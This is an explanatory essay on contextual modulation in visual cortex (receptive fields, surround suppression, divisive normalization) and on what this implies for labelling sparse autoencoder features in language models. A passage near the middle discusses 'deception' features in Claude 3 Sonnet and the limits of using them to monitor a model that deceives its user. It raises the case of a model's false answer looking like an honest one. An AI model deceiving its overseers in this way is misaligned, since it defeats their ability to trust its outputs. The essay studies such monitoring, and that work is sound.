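# Contextual modulation in visual cortex and the meaning of neural network features

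## What does it mean to give a neuron or a feature a fixed meaning?

Contextual modulation is a change in how a neuron responds to a stimulus, depending on what else is in view, what the animal saw a moment ago, or what task it is doing. Researchers have studied it most closely in visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. The classic account of visual cortex began from nearly the opposite idea, that each neuron stands for one thing, such as an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, whatever else is in view.

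Research on language models relies on a similar idea. A language model is an artificial neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To see what goes on inside one, researchers break its internal activity into thousands or millions of "features", give each a short description in words, and assume that the description applies whenever the feature is active. If the neurons of visual cortex turned out not to have fixed meanings, the features of a language model might not have them either. Whether the features have fixed meanings depends on what "meaning" refers to, and the early recordings from cats and frogs already illustrate most of the distinctions needed to answer the question.

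### Receptive fields and tuning curves

A neuron signals by firing brief electrical impulses, which a fine electrode beside it can pick up. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) used such electrodes to record from 24 anaesthetised cats. They immobilised the cats' eyes, shone small spots of light on the retina for about a second at a time, and noted whether light at each position made the cell fire more or less. They called the area of retina where light could influence a cell's firing the cell's receptive field, a term from earlier work on the eye. They recorded from several hundred cells and based their findings on 45, each of which they studied for two to nine hours.

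The receptive fields were divided into areas where light increased firing and areas where it suppressed firing. One cell had a suppressive vertical strip, 1 degree of visual angle wide and 4 degrees long, with an excitatory area on either side. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) The effects cancelled out when light fell on both kinds of area at once, so a spot big enough to cover the whole field usually had no effect. Another cell had the reverse layout, with an excitatory strip down the middle. It responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light and not at all to a horizontal one, because the vertical slit lay along the excitatory strip and avoided the flanks, while the horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks. As Hubel and Wiesel turned the slit step by step towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum.

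A tuning curve plots the cell's firing against the angle of the slit. Here it would be a hump that peaks at vertical, and "a vertical-edge cell" is shorthand for the location of that peak. The curve shows how firing varies with one property of the stimulus while the experimenter holds everything else fixed, in this case by using one slit of constant size and brightness on an otherwise plain background.

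In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on 303 cells. They classed 233 as "simple", meaning that a map of the cell's responses to small spots roughly predicted its response to any other shape. Such maps did not predict the responses of the other 70, which they classed as "complex". One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size, but responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere within a field 3 degrees across. That cell's activity therefore gives some information about the slit's orientation and much less about its exact position.

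Both papers described cells under particular conditions. In the earlier one, Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that the size of a receptive field might depend on the size and intensity of the spot and on the background light, and that they had not studied such changes systematically. They were reassured because the same cell gave similar maps with two methods of stimulation that differed greatly in brightness.

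### Feature detectors and Barlow's doctrine

Going from "this cell fires most to vertical slits" to "this cell detects vertical edges" requires an extra claim, and the clearest early statement of it comes from work on frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that laws found with small spots of light could be true but misleading, because an eye might respond to patterns that spots never present. They recorded from single optic nerve fibres while using a magnet on the outside of an aluminium hemisphere to move objects across its inner surface, in front of the frog. They first looked for the stimulus that most excited a fibre, then for the aspect of that stimulus that caused the response, such that varying everything else made little difference.

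A tuning curve has a peak whether or not other properties matter, but a feature detector must meet that second condition, because its activity can signal one property of the input only if the other properties leave that activity more or less unchanged. Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre that roughly met the condition, for sustained contrast, convexity, moving edges and dimming. A contrast fibre fired when the sharp edge of an object moved into its field and stopped there. It kept firing whatever the shape of the edge, whether the object was lighter or darker than the background, and across large changes in illumination. They confined their interpretation to the frog. They also noted earlier evidence that a ring around a receptive field can alter a cell's response but cannot make the cell fire by itself, an early example of the surround effects discussed in the next section.

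Horace Barlow, a British physiologist, had worked on the same frog cells. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that at first he hardly believed the claims, but by then he was describing the cells as performing "feature extraction", a step that people working on pattern recognition had come to regard as necessary. He went on to turn the idea into a general doctrine. In 1972 Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, proposed five "dogmas" about neurons and perception:

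- To understand nervous function, look at interactions between cells, not at anything larger or smaller.
- The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
- Development and experience match each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input.
- Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as a word stands for.
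- A high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds to high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

The last dogma runs in a different direction from a tuning curve. A tuning curve starts from the stimulus and gives the response. Barlow's fifth dogma starts from the response and gives a degree of confidence about the stimulus. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(feature | firing) = P(firing | feature) × P(feature) / P(firing)

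The probability that a feature is present when a cell fires also depends on P(feature), how common the feature is. Suppose a cell fires for 90% of vertical edges and 5% of other inputs. If one input in ten is a vertical edge, there is about a 67% chance that the input is a vertical edge when the cell fires. If only one in a hundred is, the chance drops to about 15%, even though the cell's tuning is the same.

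The doctrine drew criticism early. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, a textbook chapter, read the fourth dogma as a claim that the relation between a high-level cell and a percept is fixed, so that if other influences change what someone perceives, a different cell must have become the most active. He objected that an experimenter can never rule out that some untried stimulus would drive the cell just as hard. One group had reported cells in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys that seemed specific to a single class of call, but a more thorough study later found that a given cell would usually respond to more than one class. The research on cat cortex had also begun with an unplanned stimulus. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the field, the cells did not respond to the circular spots that Hubel and Wiesel first used, until in 1958 they slid a black dot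 into their instrument and a cell suddenly fired rapidly.

The recent paper *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4 have an elevated resting firing rate, which one visual feature raises and a different one lowers. Naming such a neuron after only the feature that raises its rate leaves out the information carried by decreases in its firing.

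### From neurons to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, from that token and the text before it. An artificial neuron is one position in this list. The obvious way to study these neurons is the way Hubel and Wiesel studied cells, by finding out what makes each one active and writing that down.

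Many neurons can't be given a single fixed meaning because they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

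One proposed cause is superposition, a scheme in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero gives that feature's readout. When only the second feature is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are 0, which is correct. When the second and third are present together, the activations add up to (−1, 0) and each of the two reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel and every readout is 0. Superposition therefore causes little interference if features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once, but the readouts become noisy when many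 occur together. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so no single label fits it.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried training models in which hardly any neurons were active at once, which removes superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a penalty of ln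 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, because its penalty is lower.

If the meaningful units are directions, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations out of a few elements from a large fixed dictionary. Write x for the list of activations at one token. The encoder computes the activity of feature i:

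fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its feature's activity, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many tokens, the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

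The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one token, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to compensate. This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had worked with a one-layer model with 512 neurons and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of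 the variance in the activations, with the rest not covered by any label in the dictionary.

The two terms of the loss are close to Barlow's second dogma, that sensory systems represent their input as completely as possible with as few active units as possible. The SAE also descends from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 as a model of visual cortex. They represented patches of natural images as sums of a few elements from a learned set, and the learned elements resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) places the SAE in that tradition, as a way to recover sparse features that a network has superimposed. A later section discusses sparse coding as an explanation of context effects in the brain.

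The SAE has separate encoder weights wᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ for each feature. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and the decoder determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. The loss doesn't depend on what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that nothing in the training ties those effects to the conditions that activate the feature.

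### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbers, and researchers describe them in words afterwards. Their basic procedure is similar to Lettvin's. They run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and look for what those passages share. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. For one feature in their largest dictionary, the examples were all about the Golden Gate Bridge.

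People cannot read through the passages that activate each of millions of features, so a language model has to do it. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a typical pipeline. One model receives passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a short explanation of the feature. A second model receives the explanation and a mix of passages, and has to predict which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $1,300 with this pipeline, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

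A label can be too broad or too narrow. For a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. EleutherAI found that explanations written from the top examples alone tend to be too narrow and fit the feature's weaker activity poorly. Passages sampled from the feature's whole range of activity gave better labels. Overly broad labels are harder to catch, because randomly chosen passages in which the feature is inactive rarely come close to activating it and so barely test the label. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences to fit each explanation, the sentences failed to activate the feature for a significant share of the explanations. The model may have written poor examples, or the explanations may have missed part of the context on which the feature depends. Mollon's worry about untried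 stimuli also applies here, although a computer can try far more stimuli than a physiologist can.

### Three senses of "meaning"

A household smoke alarm helps to separate three things that people have in mind when they say what a signal means.

- The activation condition is the set of inputs that turn the signal on. For the alarm these are particles in its sensing chamber, whether they come from a burning sofa, a slice of toast or a hot shower.
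- The content is what someone who notices the signal can correctly infer from it. At breakfast the alarm probably means toast. At three in the morning, with everyone in bed, it is much better evidence of a fire.
- The downstream effect is what changes later in the system because of the signal. In one building the alarm only makes a noise, and in another it also unlocks the doors and calls the fire brigade.

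One of the three can change while another stays the same. The alarm's content changes between breakfast and the middle of the night even though the sensor does not, for the same reason that it changed in the example of the vertical edges. Someone could rewire the alarm to the doors without changing what sets it off. The word "fire" on the box names what the buyer hopes to infer, not the particles the device responds to.

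For a neuron in visual cortex, the tuning curve describes part of the activation condition, and Barlow's fifth dogma is a claim about content. The downstream effect is whatever the neuron's impulses do to other cells, which recordings from a single cell do not show. For an SAE feature, the passages that activate it give the activation condition, and researchers measure the downstream effect by changing the feature's activity and observing the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature whose activation condition and downstream effect had little in common. It was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, and it made words like "her" and "she" more likely to come next. A label based only on the activating text would have left out this effect.

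Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good dictionary should have features whose activation conditions and downstream effects a person can describe, and that the two descriptions should be consistent. One could then monitor a network for a given feature, or alter its behaviour predictably by changing the feature's value. People who oversee a model want labels for these purposes because a false answer and an honest one can look the same in the model's output. A reliable label on the internal activity would let them catch the false answer, or intervene before the model gave it.

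The label "deception" best shows the gap between a feature's activation condition, its content and its downstream effect. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they connected with lying and deception. The label describes an activation condition, since the feature is active on passages in which someone deceives someone or deception is the topic. A monitor that raises a warning whenever the feature is active relies on the feature having a more specific content, that the model itself is deceiving its user now. A request to summarise a spy novel could activate the feature strongly while the model is doing nothing wrong. Someone who suppresses the feature to make the model honest relies on its downstream effect.

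Templeton and colleagues looked at more than the examples that activate a feature. For four features with straightforward interpretations, including the Golden Gate Bridge, they tested separately whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active and whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a fitting way. They also report that manipulating their deception features influenced the model's output. These manipulations provide evidence about downstream effects in the settings they tried. The first test comes closer to a feature's content, but it concerns what is in the text, so a passage about a liar would meet it as easily as a lie would. They warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

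## How does the surround change a visual neuron's response?

Hubel and Wiesel based their tuning curves on slits of light against plain backgrounds. From the 1960s on, physiologists found that a pattern outside a cell's receptive field can change how strongly the cell responds to a pattern inside it, even though the outer pattern alone evokes no firing. The region where patterns have this effect is called the surround, and patterns there usually weaken the response.

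*Lateral inhibition between orientation detectors in the cat's visual cortex* (Blakemore and Tobin, 1972) is an early report of surround effects. Later authors cite it for the finding that the surround suppresses a neuron's response most when the patterns inside and outside the receptive field have the same orientation. Allman, Miezin and McGuinness reviewed work of this kind in 1985 and linked the effects to comparisons between one part of a scene and the rest.

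### Textures and gratings around the receptive field

*Neural Responses to Texture Patterns in Area V1 of the Alert Monkey* (Knierim, 1991) reports recordings from awake macaques in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. James Knierim placed a short bar in the middle of a cell's receptive field, either alone or surrounded by a texture of many similar bars outside the field. Adding the surrounding bars reduced the response by about 35% on average. Of the 122 cells that Knierim and David Van Essen analysed in detail, almost 80% were significantly suppressed by at least one of the textures.

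Many cells fired more when the outer bars were at right angles to the central one than when all the bars were parallel. This difference in firing may help explain why people immediately notice a lone horizontal bar among vertical ones.

Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, measured the surround with gratings, patterns of blurred light and dark stripes. They recorded from 352 V1 cells in anaesthetised macaques. They found each cell's preferred orientation, stripe width and drift speed, then showed circular patches of that grating from 0.15 to 15.7 degrees across. The response typically rose with patch size, peaked and then fell. In the 305 cells they could analyse, the response to the largest patches was on average 38% below its peak. In cells with measurable suppression, the surround was about three times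 as wide as the patch that gave the peak response.

*Mechanisms of Surround Suppression Effect on the Contrast Sensitivity of V1 Neurons* reports that larger gratings suppressed 61 of 93 cells from four cats, made no difference to 24 and increased the response of 8. Among the suppressed cells, the average reduction was 21%.

The border between receptive field and surround is also blurry. Cavanaugh and colleagues describe a cell that responded most to a patch 1.3 degrees across. They tested a ring that began at the edge of this patch and extended to a diameter of 2.7 degrees. Adding the ring to the patch reduced the response by 20%. Adding the same ring to a larger ring, which evoked no response by itself, made the cell fire at about 30% of its maximum. The ring could therefore excite or suppress the cell, depending on what else was on the screen. More than half of the cells they tested with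 rings had a zone like this.

Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround*, showed 34 cells drifting gratings in every combination of eight directions in the centre and eight in the surround. When the centre grating drifted in the cell's preferred direction, a surround grating drifting in the same direction cut the response by about 40% on average. A surround drifting in the opposite direction was about half as effective, and surrounds at right angles to the centre had the least effect. When the centre grating was not the preferred one, the most suppressive surround usually matched the centre grating rather than the cell's preference.

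Suppression also depended on the position of the surround stimulus. In 113 cells, the same team placed pairs of small patches on opposite sides of the receptive field. The most suppressive patches tended to be those whose stripes pointed towards the field, as if a single contour ran through the patches and the field. A V1 cell would therefore tend to respond less to a piece of a long contour than to the same piece alone.

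### The circuits behind the surround

In *Circuits and Mechanisms for Surround Modulation in Visual Cortex*, Angelucci, Bijanzadeh and colleagues (2017) argue that the surround's effect on a neuron depends on three sets of connections, which cover different distances and act at different times.

Feedforward connections carry signals from the retina to V1 through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), and most end in layer 4C, a middle layer of the cortex. Cells in the retina and LGN have suppressive surrounds of their own, so a large grating weakens the input to V1 before any cortical circuit acts on it. In cats, some suppression from the near part of the surround remained when experimenters used drugs to block inhibition within V1. But the surrounds of LGN cells in cats and monkeys are small and depend little on orientation, so they can't account for suppression that comes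 from far away or is much stronger for parallel stripes.

Horizontal connections could supply the orientation tuning. They are the axons of excitatory V1 cells, which run for millimetres within a layer and, in the upper layers, mostly link cells that prefer similar orientations. Suppose a cell responds to a vertical grating. Adding vertical stripes around the grating excites neighbouring cells that also prefer vertical. Their axons excite inhibitory cells close to the first cell, so the first cell fires less. These axons reach over an area two to three times as wide as the first cell's receptive field.

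V1 receives feedback from areas such as V2, V3 and MT, where cells have larger receptive fields. Angelucci and colleagues think only feedback can explain effects from the far surround, which in primates can come from 12.5 degrees or more away.

Suppression could arrive late through either horizontal or feedback connections. To help distinguish the two routes, Bair, Cavanaugh and Movshon (2003), in *Time Course and Time–Distance Relationships for Surround Suppression in Macaque V1 Neurons*, switched on surround gratings that began at different distances from the receptive field and measured how much later suppression arrived from the more distant ones. The signals appeared to cross 6 to 8 millimetres of cortex at about 1 metre per second. Horizontal axons conduct at only 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second, so 7 millimetres would take them 18 to 70 milliseconds instead of 7. Feedback fibres are roughly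 ten times as fast as horizontal ones, and a single feedback cell with a large receptive field can respond to both near and distant stimuli. In the study, which covered 92 cells, strong suppression arrived about 30 milliseconds earlier than weak suppression and sometimes arrived before the cell's own excitatory response.

*Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* separates effects that these experiments had mixed together. The experimenters kept 106 macaque cells firing with a steady grating in the receptive field, changed the orientation of a surround grating at random every 20 milliseconds, and worked out which orientations had preceded more or fewer impulses than a blank surround did. Three effects emerged:

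| Effect of the surround | Share of cells | Average time of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression at every orientation | 55% | 55 ms |
| Facilitation at the preferred orientation | 25% | 60 ms |
| Suppression tuned to orientation | 79% | 76 ms |

Many cells showed more than one of these effects, and 15 showed none. The order agrees with Knierim's recordings, in which general suppression appeared 7 to 10 milliseconds after the population began to respond, and the effect of orientation appeared 10 to 15 milliseconds after that. The order also fits a fast, untuned contribution from the LGN followed by a slower, tuned one from the cortex. The findings on layers fit less well, because Angelucci and colleagues describe surround effects in layer 4C as untuned, while the later study found tuned suppression in both of its subdivisions.

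Recordings from many layers at once have added evidence for feedback. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* (Zhu, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from V1 in two anaesthetised macaques, made with probes that had hundreds of recording sites. The experimenters showed a large square with one edge across the receptive fields, and positioned it so that this edge was, for example, sometimes the square's left side and sometimes its right. An area of 8 by 16 degrees around the receptive fields looked identical in both cases. Yet 133 of 621 cells (21%) responded differently depending on which side of the edge the square was on, an effect known as border ownership.

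Zhu and colleagues then compared the timing of impulses in different layers. With the squares, the layers that receive most of the feedback and horizontal input fired earlier relative to the middle layers than they did with small gratings. Pairs of cells with a larger shift also tended to show stronger border ownership. This correlation was fairly weak, and a statistical model relating border ownership to the timing explained about 11% of the variation. The analysis also pooled the layers that receive feedback with those that receive horizontal input. The main evidence for feedback in particular is speed, since border ownership appears within about 10 to 35 milliseconds of the first response.

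The type of inhibitory cell that suppresses a neuron may depend on the size of the stimulus. In *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing*, Wu, Chau and colleagues (2026) fitted circuit models to the responses of several types of cell in mouse V1. In the ten best models, cells that contain the protein parvalbumin supplied most of the inhibition when the stimulus was small. When it was large, cells that contain somatostatin supplied most of the inhibition to neurons at its centre. Without connections among the upper-layer cells, the models still produced surround suppression because those cells' inputs were already suppressed, but the responses peaked at the wrong stimulus sizes. Mouse circuits may not match those of monkeys, since many LGN cells in mice are selective for orientation.

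### Receptive fields that grow at low contrast

The surround's effect can depend on contrast, the difference in brightness between a grating's light and dark stripes. In 1997 Levitt and Lund found that the same surround could suppress the response to a high-contrast centre and strengthen the response to a low-contrast one. Two years later Sceniak and colleagues reported that V1 cells prefer larger gratings when contrast is low. Cavanaugh and colleagues confirmed this in 79 cells. At 6% contrast, the patch that gave the strongest response was on average about 2.5 times as wide as at high contrast. The preferred size also grew as cells adapted to a stimulus, reaching about 1.8 times its initial value after 3 seconds.

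Hubel and Wiesel had not studied such changes systematically, and this one was large. One possible explanation is that a cell collects excitation from a wider area when the stimulus is faint. Another is that the area stays the same but the surround weakens, revealing the less sensitive edges of the field.

Cavanaugh and colleagues compared these explanations with a model that has a bell-shaped centre inside a wider bell-shaped surround. For a patch of diameter x, the response is

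R(x) = k_c L_c(x) / (1 + k_s L_s(x))

where L_c and L_s measure how much of the centre and surround the patch covers, and k_c and k_s set their strengths. They fitted three versions. When only the strength of the centre could change with contrast, the average error was 0.99, after adjustment for the number of free parameters. Letting the strength of the surround change as well reduced it to 0.86. Letting the width of the centre change too raised it to 1.14, because the slightly closer fit did not justify the extra parameter. So the data favour a receptive field of fixed extent whose measured size depends on how strongly the surround is active.

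### Divisive normalization

The surround is in the denominator of that formula, so it divides the response instead of subtracting from it. Carandini (2004) argues in *Receptive fields and suppressive fields in the early visual system* that such division explains many effects at once. The general form is called divisive normalization, and a simple version follows from a few facts about V1 cells.

Start with the drive, D, a weighted sum of the light and dark in the receptive field. If a cell simply reported D, doubling the contrast would always double its response. Real responses level off. They also fall when a stimulus that does not excite the cell appears elsewhere. Both facts suggest dividing by a second quantity, N, the pooled activity of many neurons, including some whose receptive fields lie in the surround:

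R = D² / (σ² + N²)

The constant σ keeps the denominator above zero and sets how active the pool must be before it matters. Squaring makes the response rise steeply at first. Since D and N both grow with contrast c, they can be written as cd and cn, which gives

R = c²d² / (σ² + c²n²)

At low contrast, σ² dominates the denominator, so the response grows with the square of the contrast. As contrast rises, σ² matters less and the response levels off at d²/n².

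Suppose σ is 10 and a cell's drive is 20 for a vertical bar and 10 for a tilted one. The pool is 20 when the bar appears alone, and a textured surround raises it to 40.

| | Bar alone (N = 20) | Bar with surround (N = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar (D = 20) | 400/500 = 0.80 | 400/1,700 = 0.24 |
| Tilted bar (D = 10) | 100/500 = 0.20 | 100/1,700 = 0.06 |

Both responses fall by 71%, so the cell still prefers vertical by four to one. The tuning curve gets lower but keeps its shape. Subtraction would have a different result: taking 0.56 from each response would leave 0.24 for the vertical bar and silence the cell for the tilted one. (The example exaggerates the typical effect. A rise in N from 20 to between 26 and 27 would be enough to produce the average suppression of 38% in macaques.)

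However, a response near 0.2 could now come from either a tilted bar alone or a nearly vertical bar in a textured scene. In the terms of the smoke alarm example, the activation condition now includes the surround, so anyone who sees only the firing rate is less certain of its content. A later section discusses whether other neurons could supply the missing information.

With the same equation, a cell's preferred size can depend on contrast. Suppose that enlarging a grating raises D from 20 to 24, because the edges of the receptive field add a little drive, and raises N from 20 to 40. At high contrast, the response falls from 0.80 to 0.34. If the contrast is ten times lower, D rises from 2 to 2.4 and N from 2 to 4, and the response rises from 0.038 to 0.050 because σ is now the largest term in the denominator. The larger grating therefore suppresses the cell at high contrast and facilitates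 it at low contrast, with no change to the cell's connections.

To test division against subtraction more directly, Cavanaugh and colleagues varied the contrasts of centre and surround independently in 66 cells. Subtraction gave the best fit for fewer than a quarter of them. Division fit only modestly better on average, with errors of 2.15 and 2.24 for two forms of division and 2.38 for subtraction. Large gratings pushed only 2 of 106 cells below their resting rate, which also suggests division, because subtraction could easily push responses below that rate.

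### Where normalization falls short

Some cells fire more when a surround appears, although a surround that contributes only to N can never increase a response. Much of this facilitation may come from stimuli that touch the edge of the receptive field and so add to D. Early methods made it likely that researchers would mistake part of the receptive field for the surround. When Cavanaugh and colleagues mapped receptive fields with small bars of light, they measured fields about half as wide as when they used gratings.

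*Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* supports this explanation. The surround grating facilitated responses in 43 of 47 cells when it extended halfway into the receptive field, but in only 4 of 47 when it began twice as far from the center as the field's border.

Cavanaugh and colleagues also saw facilitation in some cells when the surround was at right angles to the preferred orientation, which is harder to explain by extra drive. They suggest that the surround may instead inhibit the neurons that suppress these cells, which would lower N. The simple equation cannot produce this effect because nothing in it inhibits the pool. Carandini expects that a version in which the pooled neurons suppress one another would reproduce it.

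The equation also predicts that a fixed surround suppresses the response less as the centre's contrast rises, which the data support only partly. In the worked example, the surround adds 1,200 to N². If the contrast of the central bar doubles while the surround stays the same, the vertical bar's response is 0.94 alone and 0.55 with the surround, so the surround removes 41% of the response instead of 71%. But in the test with 66 cells, a model in which the surround removes the same share at every centre contrast fitted slightly better than one in which the share falls as centre contrast rises. A model that combined the two fitted better than either.

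A pool that weights both sides of the receptive field equally cannot explain border ownership, because N is the same whether the square lies to the left or the right, but the neuron's response changes. The pool would need unequal weights, or the signal would have to come from neurons that respond to whole figures.

A good fit also doesn't identify the mechanism. Carandini points out that a cell could divide its input if inhibition made its membrane leakier, or if heavily used synapses ran low on transmitter. Transmitter depletion could explain why a grating laid over another inside the receptive field suppresses the response, but not why a grating outside the field does. The same equation may therefore describe two different processes.

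The result that is hardest to explain with a fixed pool is that the most suppressive surround tends to match the stimulus in the centre. Cavanaugh and colleagues think overlap between centre and surround could produce an apparent match, whereas Angelucci and colleagues attribute the match to interactions among nearby V1 cells. If the match is real, a vertical surround may raise N more when the central bar is vertical than when it is tilted. The two responses would then have different denominators, so the four-to-one preference for vertical might not hold.

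## Does context change what a neuron prefers, or only how strongly it responds?

Normalization with a fixed pool lowers a cell's tuning curve without moving its peak, so a label like "vertical" still describes the bar that drives the cell best. If the peak moves, the label is no longer accurate.

The peak of a cell's tuning curve can move if the suppressive pool N depends on how well the centre and surround match. Suppose σ is 10, as in the earlier example, and a cell's drive is 20 for a vertical bar and 15 for a slightly tilted one. With either bar alone, N is 20, and the responses are 0.80 and 0.45. Adding a vertical surround raises N to 40 for the vertical bar but only to 25 for the tilted one. The responses become 400/1,700 = 0.24 and 225/725 = 0.31, so the cell now fires more to the tilted bar.

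Even then, the cell may not have lost its meaning. Any cell that responds to whole images in a regular way has a fixed description, provided the description covers enough of the image. A description that lists every scene separately is no help, but a short addition to the label, such as "and the object is on the left", is useful if it also holds in scenes that weren't used to find it. In that case, the cell had a richer meaning from the start, and the original experiments were too simple to reveal it.

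### Shifts of preferred orientation

Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel reported in *The influence of contextual stimuli on the orientation selectivity of cells* (1990) that the surround could shift the preferred orientation of cells in the primary visual cortex of cats. It could also widen or narrow a cell's tuning curve, and inhibit or facilitate the response depending on the surround's orientation. Gilbert and Wiesel concluded that the filtering properties of these cells are not necessarily fixed.

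They connected the shifts with the tilt illusion, in which a vertical pattern looks slightly tilted when the pattern around it is tilted. To see how the shifts could cause it, suppose that a surround tilted 15 degrees clockwise moves every cell's preference 3 degrees clockwise. The cell that responds most to a vertical centre is now the one that used to prefer 3 degrees anticlockwise. If later stages of the brain still interpret that cell's response according to its old preference, the centre will look tilted 3 degrees anticlockwise, away from the surround, which is the usual direction of the illusion.

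Clear shifts seem to be uncommon, though. When other experimenters tested 13 cat cells with surrounds tilted away from the preferred orientation, only two shifted clearly, both towards the surround's orientation. Suppression that is strongest when centre and surround match would push the peak the other way. *The "silent" surround of V1 receptive fields*, a review by Seriès, Lorenceau and Frégnac (2003), mentions shifts of preference only briefly, among effects that few studies had documented.

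The tilt illusion is weak evidence that single cells change their preferred orientation. In *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute the illusion to changes in how precisely the visual system encodes orientation when a surround is present. Precision could change because cells fire more or less, because their tuning narrows, or because their preferred orientations shift.

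A label for what a neuron prefers holds up better when context changes the width of the neuron's tuning curve than when it shifts the peak. If the peak stays in place, a narrower curve even makes the label more exact. Sainsbury, Diana and Meyer (2022), in *Topographically Localized Modulation of Tectal Cell Spatial Tuning by Complex Natural Scenes*, recorded from the tectum, the largest visual area of the zebrafish brain. They showed young fish a small dot that moved like prey at one of seven positions, against either a grey screen or a photograph of gravel. In all seven fish, the cells' tuning for position was narrower on average against the gravel. Only cells covering the part of the visual field where prey is most likely to trigger hunting showed this sharpening.

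### Cells that respond to a mismatch

A surround at right angles to the centre suppresses many V1 cells less than a parallel one does. In 1995, Sillito and colleagues reported a stronger effect in monkeys, in which some cells fired more to a grating with a surround at right angles than to the best grating alone. According to Seriès and colleagues, this could happen even when the central grating was not at the cell's preferred orientation. That suggests the cells were responding to the difference between the two orientations rather than to either one.

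An idealised mismatch cell would behave like this:

| | Vertical surround | Horizontal surround |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical centre | Weak response | Strong response |
| Horizontal centre | Strong response | Weak response |

"A break in orientation" is a better label for such a cell than "vertical", because it fits all four cases, whereas the cell has no preferred orientation when its responses are averaged over surrounds. An experimenter who used only isolated bars could not have found this label.

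Researchers dispute how many real cells behave this way. Seriès and colleagues note that the effect appeared mainly when the central grating had high contrast, and that at moderate contrast surrounds of every orientation often suppressed the response. The effect also seemed absent in cats. In one experiment, researchers filled the receptive fields of 37 cat cells with the best grating and varied the orientation of the surround, and no cell fired more than it did to the centre alone.

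Some of the disagreement may come from how experimenters measure the receptive field, since underestimating its size can make part of it look like an excitatory surround. Seriès and colleagues also list differences in anaesthesia, attention and species, and cells vary a good deal even within one experiment.

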